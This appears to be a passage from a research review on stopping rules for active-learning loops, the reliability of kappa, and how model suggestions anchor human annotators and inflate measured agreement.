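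Losses were larger in later tests. In Kurlandski and Bloodgood's *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022), the average F-measure over five collections was 86.5 at the stopping point and 89.3 with all the labels. On university web pages, the gap was more than 12 points.

In *Hitting the Target* (2021), Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues compared 13 stopping rules on nine datasets, repeating each test 30 times. One rule, stabilizing predictions, uses the kappa between successive models. In tests with support vector machines, a type of classifier that separates categories with a boundary, this kappa followed true accuracy more closely than any other rule's measure, with a correlation of 0.85. The rule was also one of only six that stopped in every one of these tests. With a small neural network, however, it failed to stop on one dataset.

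A rule that finds the point where accuracy levels off may still stop at the wrong time for a particular project. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues therefore compare rules by total cost:

(1 − accuracy) × number of predictions × cost per mistake + number of labels × cost per label

In their mammogram example, a model reads 336,000 scans, a mistake costs $10,742 and a label costs $13.60. One percentage point of accuracy is worth about $36 million, or 2.7 million labels, so rules that stop late do best. In their marketing example, a model makes 2,000 predictions, a mistake costs $20 and a label costs $1. A percentage point is worth only 400 labels, which favours stopping sooner. Xia and colleagues add that traditional stopping rules treat every label as equally expensive, although costs vary when language models do some of the labelling.

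### What stable predictions guarantee

Bloodgood and Grothendieck proved that if the kappa between two successive models is above T, their F-measures on the stop set differ by at most

4 × (1 − T) / T

At T = 0.99, the limit is 4.0 points on the 100-point scale. It falls to 2.0 points if every item that both models label positive is truly positive. The real difference is usually smaller, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every disagreement favours the same model.

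The theorem limits only how much performance changes, so a model with an F-measure of 20 can satisfy the rule as easily as one with 90. Small changes can also add up over many rounds, even when the kappa between each pair of consecutive models is high.

Sampling error was small in the tests that Bloodgood and Grothendieck re-examined. The average variance corresponds to a standard error of about 0.005. The error grows when one category is rare. If 1% of items are positive, a stop set of 2,000 contains about 20 positives. If one model finds all 20 and the next finds 19, with no false positives, their kappa is 0.97, and that single disagreement keeps the loop running. Bloodgood and Grothendieck recommend a larger stop set in such cases, and possibly a different rule if the imbalance is extreme.

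The stop set also has to represent the data the model will work on. Kurlandski and Bloodgood tested using the remaining unlabelled pool as the stop set instead. Uncertainty sampling removes hard items from this pool, so models soon agree on the easier ones that remain. The stabilizing predictions method then stopped after an average of 1,899 labels, compared with 2,044 for a random stop set. The pools still held 91% of the data on average, so their smaller size was not the main cause. The effect was much greater on a rule that stops when confidence falls, which used 6,164 labels with a random stop set but 42,770 with the remaining pool, nearly the entire collection.

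### How a loop can settle on wrong labels

People supplied the training labels in all these replay tests. In that setting, stable predictions suggest that more labels of the same kind would teach the model little. Stability is much less informative when the model trains on its own labels, because each new model learns to reproduce the previous one's answers.

In the threshold example with the 95/5 split and a start at 0.5, kappa between successive classifiers rises above 0.99 in round 10 and stays there. The stricter version of the rule therefore ends the loop in round 12, when 41% of items have the wrong label. A larger stop set would not help, because the classifiers do agree.

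Two successive classifiers that both miss the herbal testimonials still agree on them, even when people supply all the labels. A random stop set of 2,000 adverts would contain about 12 of these testimonials. If the second classifier had learned to recognise them, kappa between two otherwise perfect classifiers would fall to about 0.93 and the loop would continue. The rule can therefore detect a mistake only when the model has just corrected it.

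### Confidence and error-bound rules

*Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (Ishibashi and Hino, 2021) divides stopping rules into those based on accuracy, confidence and stability. Accuracy can be measured by checking the model against labels that people have just supplied. Confidence rules are more vulnerable to self-labelling because of confirmation bias, in which a model trained on its own wrong labels can become more confident in them.

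One confidence rule that Pullar-Strecker and colleagues tested estimates the error rate by averaging 1 minus the model's highest class probability over the unlabelled items. The loop stops when this average is low enough, for example 1%. If the 60 testimonials each score 0.03, the estimated number of mistakes among them is 1.8 instead of 60. This estimate falls to 0.3 when further self-training lowers their scores to 0.005.

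Ishibashi and Hino's own rule applies to Bayesian models, which keep a probability distribution over possible parameter values instead of a single set. They proved a limit on how much the expected error can change when new data shifts this distribution. Their rule stops the loop when the limit falls below a chosen fraction of its value after the first new label. The proof does not require the labelled items to be random draws, so it suits active learning. Like the kappa theorem, however, it limits only the change in error, so a model whose predictions are stable but wrong can meet the condition.

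Many projects use none of these rules. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) finds that studies in that field rarely report a stopping rule and mostly continue until a fixed budget runs out. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) tested rules for when to stop checking a model's wildlife records by hand. Two rules worked better than a standard test of whether the statistical calculation had converged. Under one, checking stopped when no unchecked record was still likely to be informative. Under the other, it stopped when recent checks were no longer changing the ecological conclusions. Both rules relate more directly to the project's purpose than agreement between models does, but they still depend on the model's estimate of what it has yet to learn.

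### The Google Ads loop

Comparing the model with people brings in evidence from outside it. In August 2025, Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, described a loop of this kind at Google Ads. Its purpose is to train language models to find adverts that break Google's policies, such as clickbait. It works as follows:

1. A language model labels a large set of adverts as clickbait or benign. It starts with a written description of clickbait and at most a few examples.
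2. The system groups similar adverts into clusters, separately for each label.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the system finds pairs of adverts that are close together but have different labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the system gives priority to pairs that cover more of the data.
5. The system splits the expert labels at random, using one part to evaluate the model and the other to fine-tune it.
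6. The new model starts the next round. The loop ends when the kappa between model and experts matches the kappa among the experts, or stops improving.

The model's labels determine which adverts the experts see, but only expert labels enter the fine-tuning data, so the model does not train directly on its own mistakes. Krause and Chang do not report whether the experts could see the model's labels, which matters because seeing suggested labels can inflate agreement.

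They tested the loop on two tasks, an easier one and a harder one, with two small versions of Google's Gemini model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, roughly 95% of them benign. The expert-labelled sets were about 40% positive. The table gives kappa with the experts' labels, except in the last row, which gives the average kappa between pairs of experts.

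| Labeller | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The larger model did much better with 250 to 450 expert labels than with 100,000 crowd labels, and the smaller one did about equally well with either. The expert sets were roughly 220 to 400 times smaller. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no kappa values.

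The best models scored slightly below the crowd workers and far below the experts. Every run therefore ended because its score had stopped improving, after six rounds on the easier task and five on the harder one. The experiments never tested the first stopping condition, reaching the experts' level, so the results depend on how reliably engineers can recognise a plateau.

### Small samples and false plateaus

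The harder task had about 150 evaluation items. An approximate standard error for kappa is

√(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of items) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the model and the experts each label 40% of the items positive, chance agreement is 0.52. A kappa of 0.38 then corresponds to an observed agreement of 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% interval from about 0.23 to 0.53. The fuller formula that Bloodgood and Grothendieck use gives almost the same result. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between the model and the experts, but it is large compared with the gain one might expect from a single round.

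If the true kappa rises by 0.05 in a round and engineers score each model on a fresh set of 150 items, the measured kappa would fail to rise about one time in three. Early rounds may be noisier. If the 150 items accumulated evenly over five rounds, only 30 were available after the first, giving a standard error of about 0.17. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would require about 2,300 items, nearly six times as many expert labels as the whole experiment used for the harder task.

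Scoring successive models on the same items removes some of this noise, because they all face the same difficult cases. But reusing one set repeatedly can tune the system to it. The Google loop reduces this risk by training and evaluating on different expert labels. Some risk remains if the random split can put one advert of a pair in the training data and its closest neighbour in the evaluation set.

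### Boundary items and live traffic

The evaluation adverts also differ from the ones the model will classify in use. The system chose them because similar adverts had received different labels, and about 40% were clickbait, compared with fewer than 1% in live traffic.

Kappa can change greatly when the mix of examples changes. Suppose a model finds 63% of clickbait and wrongly flags 25% of benign adverts in a test set drawn from near the decision boundary. If 40% of that set is clickbait, kappa is 0.38. At the same rates, kappa would be 0.03 on traffic that is 1% clickbait. But ordinary benign adverts are probably easier to classify than those near the boundary. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.5% of them, kappa on the same traffic would be 0.59. A kappa of 0.38 on the boundary set is therefore compatible with either 0.03 or 0.59 on traffic.

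*SpecEval* (2025) measures whether language models follow their developers' written rules. Most responses complied, and the dominance of this one category made kappas low even among human raters. The researchers therefore gave more weight to comparisons between kappas than to their absolute size.

A changing boundary also makes a plateau in kappa harder to interpret. Each round's new items come from where the current model is inconsistent, so they may get harder as the model improves. Kappa could then stay level while performance on ordinary traffic rises.

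As with uncertainty sampling, some adverts may never reach the experts. If the model labels every herbal testimonial benign and no clickbait cluster overlaps them, the testimonials will be missing from both the training set and the evaluation set. The model and the experts could then agree perfectly on every advert the experts see.

### Human agreement as a target

The level of agreement among experts is a reasonable target for a model if everyone's mistakes are unrelated. In that case, by the agreement equation, a model that matches experts as often as they match one another is about as accurate as they are. If the model has learned mistakes that the experts share, matching them on those mistakes also raises kappa. The target is also low when experts often disagree.

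In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), for example, two language models judged answers to scientific questions and reached average kappas of 0.59 and 0.55 with experts, who reached only 0.48 with one another. Both models would have passed under the Google rule, but the paper describes the result as alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it. The experts' agreement with one another also fell below the minimum the researchers had set in advance for an adequate judge.

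Krause and Chang face a milder form of this problem. They found that expert labels needed a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, but their experts reached only 0.78 on the harder task. They promised another post on how to get good labels consistently, but it does not seem to have appeared.

Published figures for human agreement can also guide the choice of a stopping threshold. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) stops revising its instructions for a language model when the F-measure reaches 0.9. This is above the reported human agreement for disease names in two medical datasets (about 87.5%) but below that for chemical names in one of them (96%). The paper calls the threshold a heuristic and does not claim that reaching it matches human quality.

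### Similar rules in later practice

*From Tool to Teammate* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), a study of tutoring conversations, shows how much reusing an evaluation set can inflate a system's measured performance. In the study, AI coding agents rewrote the instructions for a language model that classified students' behaviour. After each revision, an agent compared the model's labels with human labels on 80 conversations, studied the disagreements and proposed another change. The stopping rule, which resembled Google's, was to end revisions once kappa had levelled off, with human agreement as the natural ceiling.

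The three agents' kappas on the 80 conversations rose from about 0.70 to between 0.91 and 0.93. Chen and colleagues then repeated the process four times, each time withholding 20 conversations from the agent. The average kappas on the withheld conversations were only 0.72 to 0.78. The instructions had improved, but most of the apparent gain was specific to the conversations the agents had access to.

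The paper describes the best held-out result, 0.78, as equal to human agreement. But 0.78 appears to be the human coders' kappa for only one of the three questions they answered about each conversation. Their combined kappa was 0.89, so the model probably had not matched human agreement.

Chen and colleagues suggest stopping when two successive revisions each improve kappa by less than 0.02. That threshold is too small for samples of this size. For a yes/no label with evenly split categories, one extra match among 80 conversations raises kappa by 0.025, and the best agent's held-out scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 across the four groups of 20. Continuing to revise did not always help, since one agent's kappa fell from 0.93 to 0.91 over three further revisions.

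The share of a model's labels that people change can be measured without a separate evaluation set. In *Correction as Annotation*, Pizzorno (2026) tracked this share while training a model to analyse the grammar of medieval inventories from Marseille. In each of nine rounds, the model labelled about 200 sentences, an expert corrected them, and the next model trained on the corrections. The share of words and punctuation marks whose labels the expert changed fell from 54% to a plateau of 14–18%. Pizzorno proposes using this plateau as a signal to stop.

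The model's own scores did not influence which sentences the expert saw, so the measure avoids the bias of a boundary sample. Accuracy at identifying how words in a sentence depend on one another also rose on a separate set, from 48% to 92%, so the fall in corrections largely reflected real improvement. But the expert always saw the model's answer first, and a drop in corrections can also mean that a checker is accepting more of the model's mistakes.

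## Experiments on people who check model labels

When a person verifies a model's label, as Pizzorno's expert did, the result is independent evidence only if the person would have chosen the same label without seeing the model's. Researchers can test this by showing a model's suggestions to some annotators but not others and comparing their labels. In several experiments, people followed the suggestions so closely that the model appeared far more accurate when measured against their labels than against labels from people who worked alone.

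### Labels with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and workers chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw no suggestions, while three other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The first of these groups saw the suggestions as a line of text, the second saw the same line with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw a form with the suggested themes already highlighted.

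The suggestions did not save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the increase may have come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The labels changed a great deal. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions visible |
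|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highlighted form produced the 38% in the last row.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against the majority labels, as a developer might, using F1, which weights precision and recall equally. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from the difference in the human labels. On one theme, health education and support from community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

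Some of the changed labels may have been improvements. The themes are open to interpretation, and agreement between annotators working alone was only low or moderate. With 20 themes to keep in mind, they may have overlooked some that they would have accepted if someone had pointed them out. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to check the changes against. A developer who saw only the 0.79 could not tell whether GPT-4 had helped annotators notice themes they had missed or had simply persuaded them.

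The difference can also change a study's conclusions. In the control group's labels, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination, with 4 cases. When GPT-4's suggestions were shown as text, it tied for second most common, with 19 cases.

### Why annotators agree more with one another

High agreement between annotators is poor evidence of careful checking if they all started from the same suggestions, because their labels can match even if none of them has looked at the item. Suppose two annotators label adverts at random, each marking the same share positive as the model does. Their kappa is 0. If each now copies the model's label on a random 90% of adverts and guesses on the rest, each annotator's kappa with the model is 0.90, and their kappa with each other is 0.90², or 0.81. The experts at Google Ads also reached a kappa of 0.81 on the easier of their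 two tasks.

Agreement can also rise for harmless reasons. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark events in surveillance-style videos and label them as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos with a model's suggestions and five without. The suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent with one another, but the variety of labels hardly changed. The researchers think the suggestions mainly helped people settle on when an event starts and ends, which is partly arbitrary.

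People's labels also matched the group consensus equally well with and without the model's suggestions. Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that this does not prove the model had no influence, because the consensus included the labels being compared with it.

### Test sets that favour the model behind them

Linguists faced this problem well before language models were commonly used to label data. Many collections of grammatically labelled text began as the output of a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. People then corrected the output, and researchers used the corrected text to score parsers.

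Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested how parsers' scores change when the reference labels are made by correcting a parser's output. They gave each of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English to five trained students in randomly assigned roles. One student labelled the sentence from scratch and another reviewed that work. Two more each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG. The students checking existing labels did not know whether a person or a program had produced them. This gave three sets of reference labels for the same sentences. The table shows the share of words that each parser linked to the right word with the right grammatical relation, according to each set.

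| Origin of the reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human labels. Turbo scored more than four points higher than RBG on a test set made by correcting Turbo's output, but RBG scored higher when the test set was made from its own output. Each parser also scored higher on the other's corrected output than on the human labels, because the two share some tendencies that reviewers did not correct.

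The fifth student ranked the competing labels without knowing where they came from. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser gave, the judges preferred the human alternative 74% to 85% of the time, depending on the type of label. When both parsers had given the label, that fell to 52% to 58%. Berzak and colleagues conclude that people can safely start from labels on which several parsers agree. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the 58% preference for human labels of which word depends on which was still statistically significant.

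Some current systems build their test sets in a similar way. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a tool for evaluating AI applications in which a language model, the judge, grades the application's responses. Human reviewers see the judge's labels while choosing their own, and the tool uses the reviewers' labels to decide whether the judge is accurate enough to use. To reduce automation bias, the tool requires reviewers to select a label themselves instead of approving the judge's.

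Earlier results suggest that requiring people to act on each label is not enough to make their labels independent of the model's. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text had to enter every label themselves, but they still adopted most of the suggestions. Berzak and colleagues marked every line and required reviewers to delete the mark before approving the line, but the reviewers' labels still favoured the parser.

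### Which mistakes people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports, a task with definite right answers. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure presented as an AI's. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

They varied three conditions, each with two settings, and tested all eight combinations:

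- People who rejected a figure either had to type the correct one or did not.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- The most accurate tenth of participants either would or would not receive a £0.75 bonus.

The researchers scored only the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or emissions category. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules on which emissions to count, even though those rules appeared on every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people handled it correctly.

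Beck and colleagues had no control group without suggestions, so the 31% does not measure anchoring. Someone who does not understand a rule will probably break it when working alone too. The figure still shows that human checks can miss most errors of a certain kind. Errors on herbal testimonials could be of this kind, because the reviewer has to know that the company's policy counts a customer's story as a medical claim.

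People who had to type corrections accepted more wrong figures, a finding emphasised in the abstract, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Raw accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a regression that controlled for people's characteristics and time spent showed no difference. More than half the scored figures in this experiment were wrong, so the balance between the two effects may differ elsewhere. If 95% of a model's labels are right, discouraging needless changes could raise overall accuracy, but more of the remaining errors would be the model's own, which retraining can reinforce.

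Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures had a clear effect. People's attitudes mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. The sceptics among them caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more of the right ones. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait that sceptics share might explain this. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts.

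### Specialists as checkers

Wrong suggestions may mislead specialists as well as crowd workers. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The gap between these figures overstates the harm from wrong suggestions compared with reading alone, because radiologists also make mistakes without suggestions.

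Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune to the AI's errors, especially given the mammogram results.

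Both experiments used planted errors, whereas *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026) studied specialists correcting a real model's output. Three senior eye specialists first marked signs of diabetic disease by hand on 51 photographs of the retina. When any two of them were compared, the area both had marked averaged 16% of the area either had marked. One of them and two junior colleagues then corrected the model's markings on 16 of the photographs, and the overlap was 71%.

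About 90% of the lesions in the corrected maps came straight from the model. The annotators left the outlines of 444 of these unchanged and edited only four. They did reject some of the model's labels, removing 13 of its 14 cotton-wool spots, a rare type of lesion that it detected badly. But they remained inconsistent where they worked on their own, and no two of them added the same lesion by hand. The senior specialist marked far more haemorrhages than colleagues did in both phases.

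Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the quality of the model's markings. They may be right, but the annotators would also have agreed if they had all missed the same mistakes. There was no independent record of which lesions were real. Different people took part in each phase, so the overlap figures from the two phases are not strictly comparable.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* uses this kind of correction in an active learning loop for the same disease. Its experts always start from the model's label, and the paper acknowledges that they may anchor on confident mistakes. It leaves measuring how often experts confirm false labels to future research, so nobody yet knows how many of the model's mistakes enter its training data as verified labels.

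The best evidence against anchoring comes from a task with less room for judgement. In *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists extracted facts such as tumour type and stage from written cancer reports, starting from a language model's draft. They also labelled 196 of the reports without the draft. Across 93 comparisons, kappa with and without the draft differed by only 0.015 on average, and 72 showed no change.

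Chow and colleagues conclude that the draft did not systematically anchor the annotators. Their result is good evidence that the draft did not inflate agreement, probably because the answers to most of the questions are written in the reports. It is weaker evidence that the draft did not influence individual labels, since kappa can stay the same while both annotators' answers move towards the draft. The pathologists also saw the same reports in both conditions, so they may have remembered some answers.

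### Effects that outlast the suggestion

A model's suggestion might also change how people label later items on their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants. Interacting with a biased AI made people's own judgements more biased, and the effect was larger than when people interacted with one another. Participants were often unaware of the AI's influence.

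This is a problem when collecting blind labels from people who normally check a model's output, because they may have absorbed some of its habits. The crowd workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions reported understanding the task better than the control group did, but did no better on questions that tested basic understanding. They may partly have been learning GPT-4's version of the themes. In the retina study, however, the senior specialist kept an old habit with haemorrhages despite the model's markings. Researchers would have to follow annotators for months to find out which effect is stronger in a labelling project.

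### When suggestions improve labels

A model's suggested labels help annotators most when the model is more accurate than they are. Fort and Sagot showed this in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (2010). Two annotators labelled the part of speech of each word in English sentences from scratch, then later relabelled the same sentences starting from the output of either a good program or a poor one.

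| Annotator | Program's accuracy | From scratch | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Weaker | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Stronger | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Stronger | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |

The good program raised the weaker annotator's accuracy by three points and barely changed the stronger one's. The poor program lowered the stronger annotator's accuracy by 2.3 points, through errors so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Each comparison covers only about 500 words, so that drop amounts to about 12 words. Practice may explain some of the weaker annotator's gains.

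The suggestions also changed the type of error. The stronger annotator made scattered mistakes when working alone but more systematic ones with the good program, typically marking a past participle as an adjective, as the program itself tended to do. This matters for retraining because, as Wilson and colleagues found with language models, random errors in the training signal largely cancel out but systematic errors do not.

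Overall accuracy can hide this change. It depends on how often the checker corrects wrong suggestions and spoils right ones:

accuracy of verified labels = model's accuracy × (1 − share of right suggestions spoiled) + (1 − model's accuracy) × share of wrong suggestions corrected

The classifier that finds 300 of the 500 false medical claims and wrongly flags 200 other adverts is 96% accurate. If a reviewer corrects half of each kind of mistake and changes no correct labels, the verified labels are 98% accurate. If the same reviewer, labelling without seeing the classifier's labels, would miss 10% of the false claims and wrongly flag 2% of the other adverts, the blind labels would be 97.6% accurate. Verification therefore looks slightly better.

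But the verified labels miss 100 false claims, while the blind labels miss 50. If the classifier missed all 60 herbal testimonials, about 30 would enter the next training set as negatives with verified labels, compared with about 6 with blind labels. Verified labels are a reasonable choice for a project that mainly needs total accuracy, but not for one that needs to find the kinds of claims the classifier misses.

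Showing suggestions also saves time. Fort and Sagot's annotators took about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to label ten sentences from scratch, but 2.5 minutes each with the good program's suggestions. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's emotion labels for 40 short texts. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for another 160 texts. With only two annotators and 40 texts, they could easily have missed moderate anchoring.

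### Human labels that secretly come from a model

Annotators may consult a model themselves even when the project shows them no suggestions. If they use its answer, the dataset records a pseudo-label as a blind label.

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study. It flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as machine-made, or 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold. Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier flagged none of these at the stricter threshold, which gives its results some support. The sample is small, so the stricter estimate has a 95%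 interval from 20% to 45%.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on another platform, Prolific, had a similar result. It estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model. In a second test with 720 workers, directly asking workers not to use one and showing them the abstract as an image they could not copy cut the estimated rate from 28% to 16%.

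Workers' own reports and the quality of their summaries were both unreliable guides to who had used a model. Thirty-one workers left strong signs of using one, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in text from ChatGPT's interface, but only 11 of them admitted it. The machine-made summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' important keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, so a quality check could have favoured them. They were also more alike than the human summaries, which is a drawback for projects that want varied human judgements.

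These rates are weak evidence about labelling in 2026. Language models have improved greatly since the rates were measured, and people are more tempted to use one to write a summary than to choose a label. But a copied label is harder to detect than a copied paragraph because it has no writing style.

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that companies had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI in their work (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). These contractors' tasks include rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers. Cox spoke to three anonymous contractors and obtained internal documents. One contractor admitted using AI and supplied what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that it bans language models on such projects and removes anyone it confirms has used one.

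The report is good evidence that some paid human feedback has come from AI and that employers treat this as a problem, since documents, a confession and a company statement all support it. It doesn't show how common the practice is. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught among thousands, but this is one person's impression of one workforce. Dismissals also miss anyone who wasn't caught, and may include people who did nothing wrong. According to one of the documents, the contractors who review others' work aren't allowed to use AI detectors, because these are unreliable. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work, all of which honest workers can also show. The report also doesn't establish how much AI-written feedback reached OpenAI's training data or whether it affected a model.

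Even a moderate rate of copying would matter in a loop. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on drift is 2δ when people supply half of the new labels. If a third of those supposedly human labels are copied from the model in training, people supply only a third of all new labels, and the limit rises to 3δ. Copying also inflates test scores. If a model agrees with careful people on 70% of items, but a third of the human labels in the test set are copies of its own answers, it will appear to agree with people on 80%.

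Labels copied from a different model would probably inflate the score less, but they would not be independent either. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against labels from people who had worked alone.

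## Tests of safeguards: checking disagreements, auditing at random and labelling blind

In most loops people can check only a small share of the labels, so it matters which items they check and whether they judge them independently of the model. A team can have people check the items on which models disagree, or items drawn at random. Checking disagreements often finds more errors per item, but it misses cases where every model makes the same mistake, which a random sample may include. Hiding the model's answer from the checkers is meant to help them recognise such mistakes.

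### Query by committee

Disagreement sampling goes back to query by committee, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* credits to Seung and colleagues in 1992. Several models train on the same labelled data but differ in some other way, such as their parameters. They vote on each unlabelled item, and people label the items on which the models disagree most. Every model fits the labels collected so far, so when the models disagree about an item, those labels aren't enough to determine how it should be labelled.

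*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives a common measure of division, vote entropy:

−Σ (share of votes for a category × logarithm of that share)

When six models vote, a three-to-three split has a vote entropy of 1 bit, a five-to-one split has 0.65 bits, and a unanimous vote has 0.

Newer systems often use language models as the committee, or have one model check another. In *ACT as Human* (2025), one model labels everything and a second estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then review the labels most likely to be wrong until their budget runs out.

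### What people gain by checking disagreements

A few hours of expert work on disagreements can improve a model's labels considerably. He, Zhou and colleagues (*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, 2026) had six language models from different companies label 6,595 remarks by tutors, using an early version of instructions written by two experts. The experts then gave feedback on the disagreements in one of several ways, and another language model used this feedback to revise the instructions. The table shows how well the six models labelled 4,032 other remarks with each version of the instructions.

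| How the instructions changed | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 53.4% |
| Language model revised them alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions about the disagreements | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled 120 disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revised them by hand | six months of meetings | 57.8% |

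Editing the model's revisions achieved almost nothing, perhaps because the model had to guess which side of each dispute the experts would take. But editing took only a third as long as labelling, so the comparison between them is uneven. The two experts had already spent six months on the project, and newcomers might not have done as well in three hours. The main comparison also lacks a group in which experts labelled 120 random remarks, so some of the gain may come from the experts' reasons rather than the choice of remarks.

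The same question applies to *A Human-in-the-Loop Pipeline for Multi-Class SRL Classification*, by Kissmehl, Viberg and colleagues. A language model had labelled some of the students' messages to chatbots by learning strategy. A label counted as suspect if the message was unlike the human-labelled examples of the same strategy. Experts reviewed 197 suspect labels and found 120 of them (61%) wrong. The number of errors per batch of about 50 fell from 42 in the first round to 28, 24 and 26 in the next three. The method may have found the worst labels first, leaving fewer obvious errors for later rounds. But without a random sample, nobody can tell whether the later batches had a higher error rate than the rest of the data.

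Correcting the labels raised the classifier's macro-F1, which averages F1 over the categories with equal weight, from 0.33 to 0.37, although the first two batches of corrections lowered it slightly. Using the same effort to label new messages that the classifier was uncertain about gave almost exactly the same result.

### Comparisons with random selection

When researchers include a random group, the advantage of targeted selection tends to be small. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) used records of simulated household tasks with inserted faults, and a classifier had to identify each fault's type and source. To reach a macro-F1 of 0.65, the classifier needed 300 labels when it selected the records it was least certain about and 400 when records were selected at random. The experiment replayed existing labels rather than collecting new ones, and the two methods' results converged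 as more labels were added.

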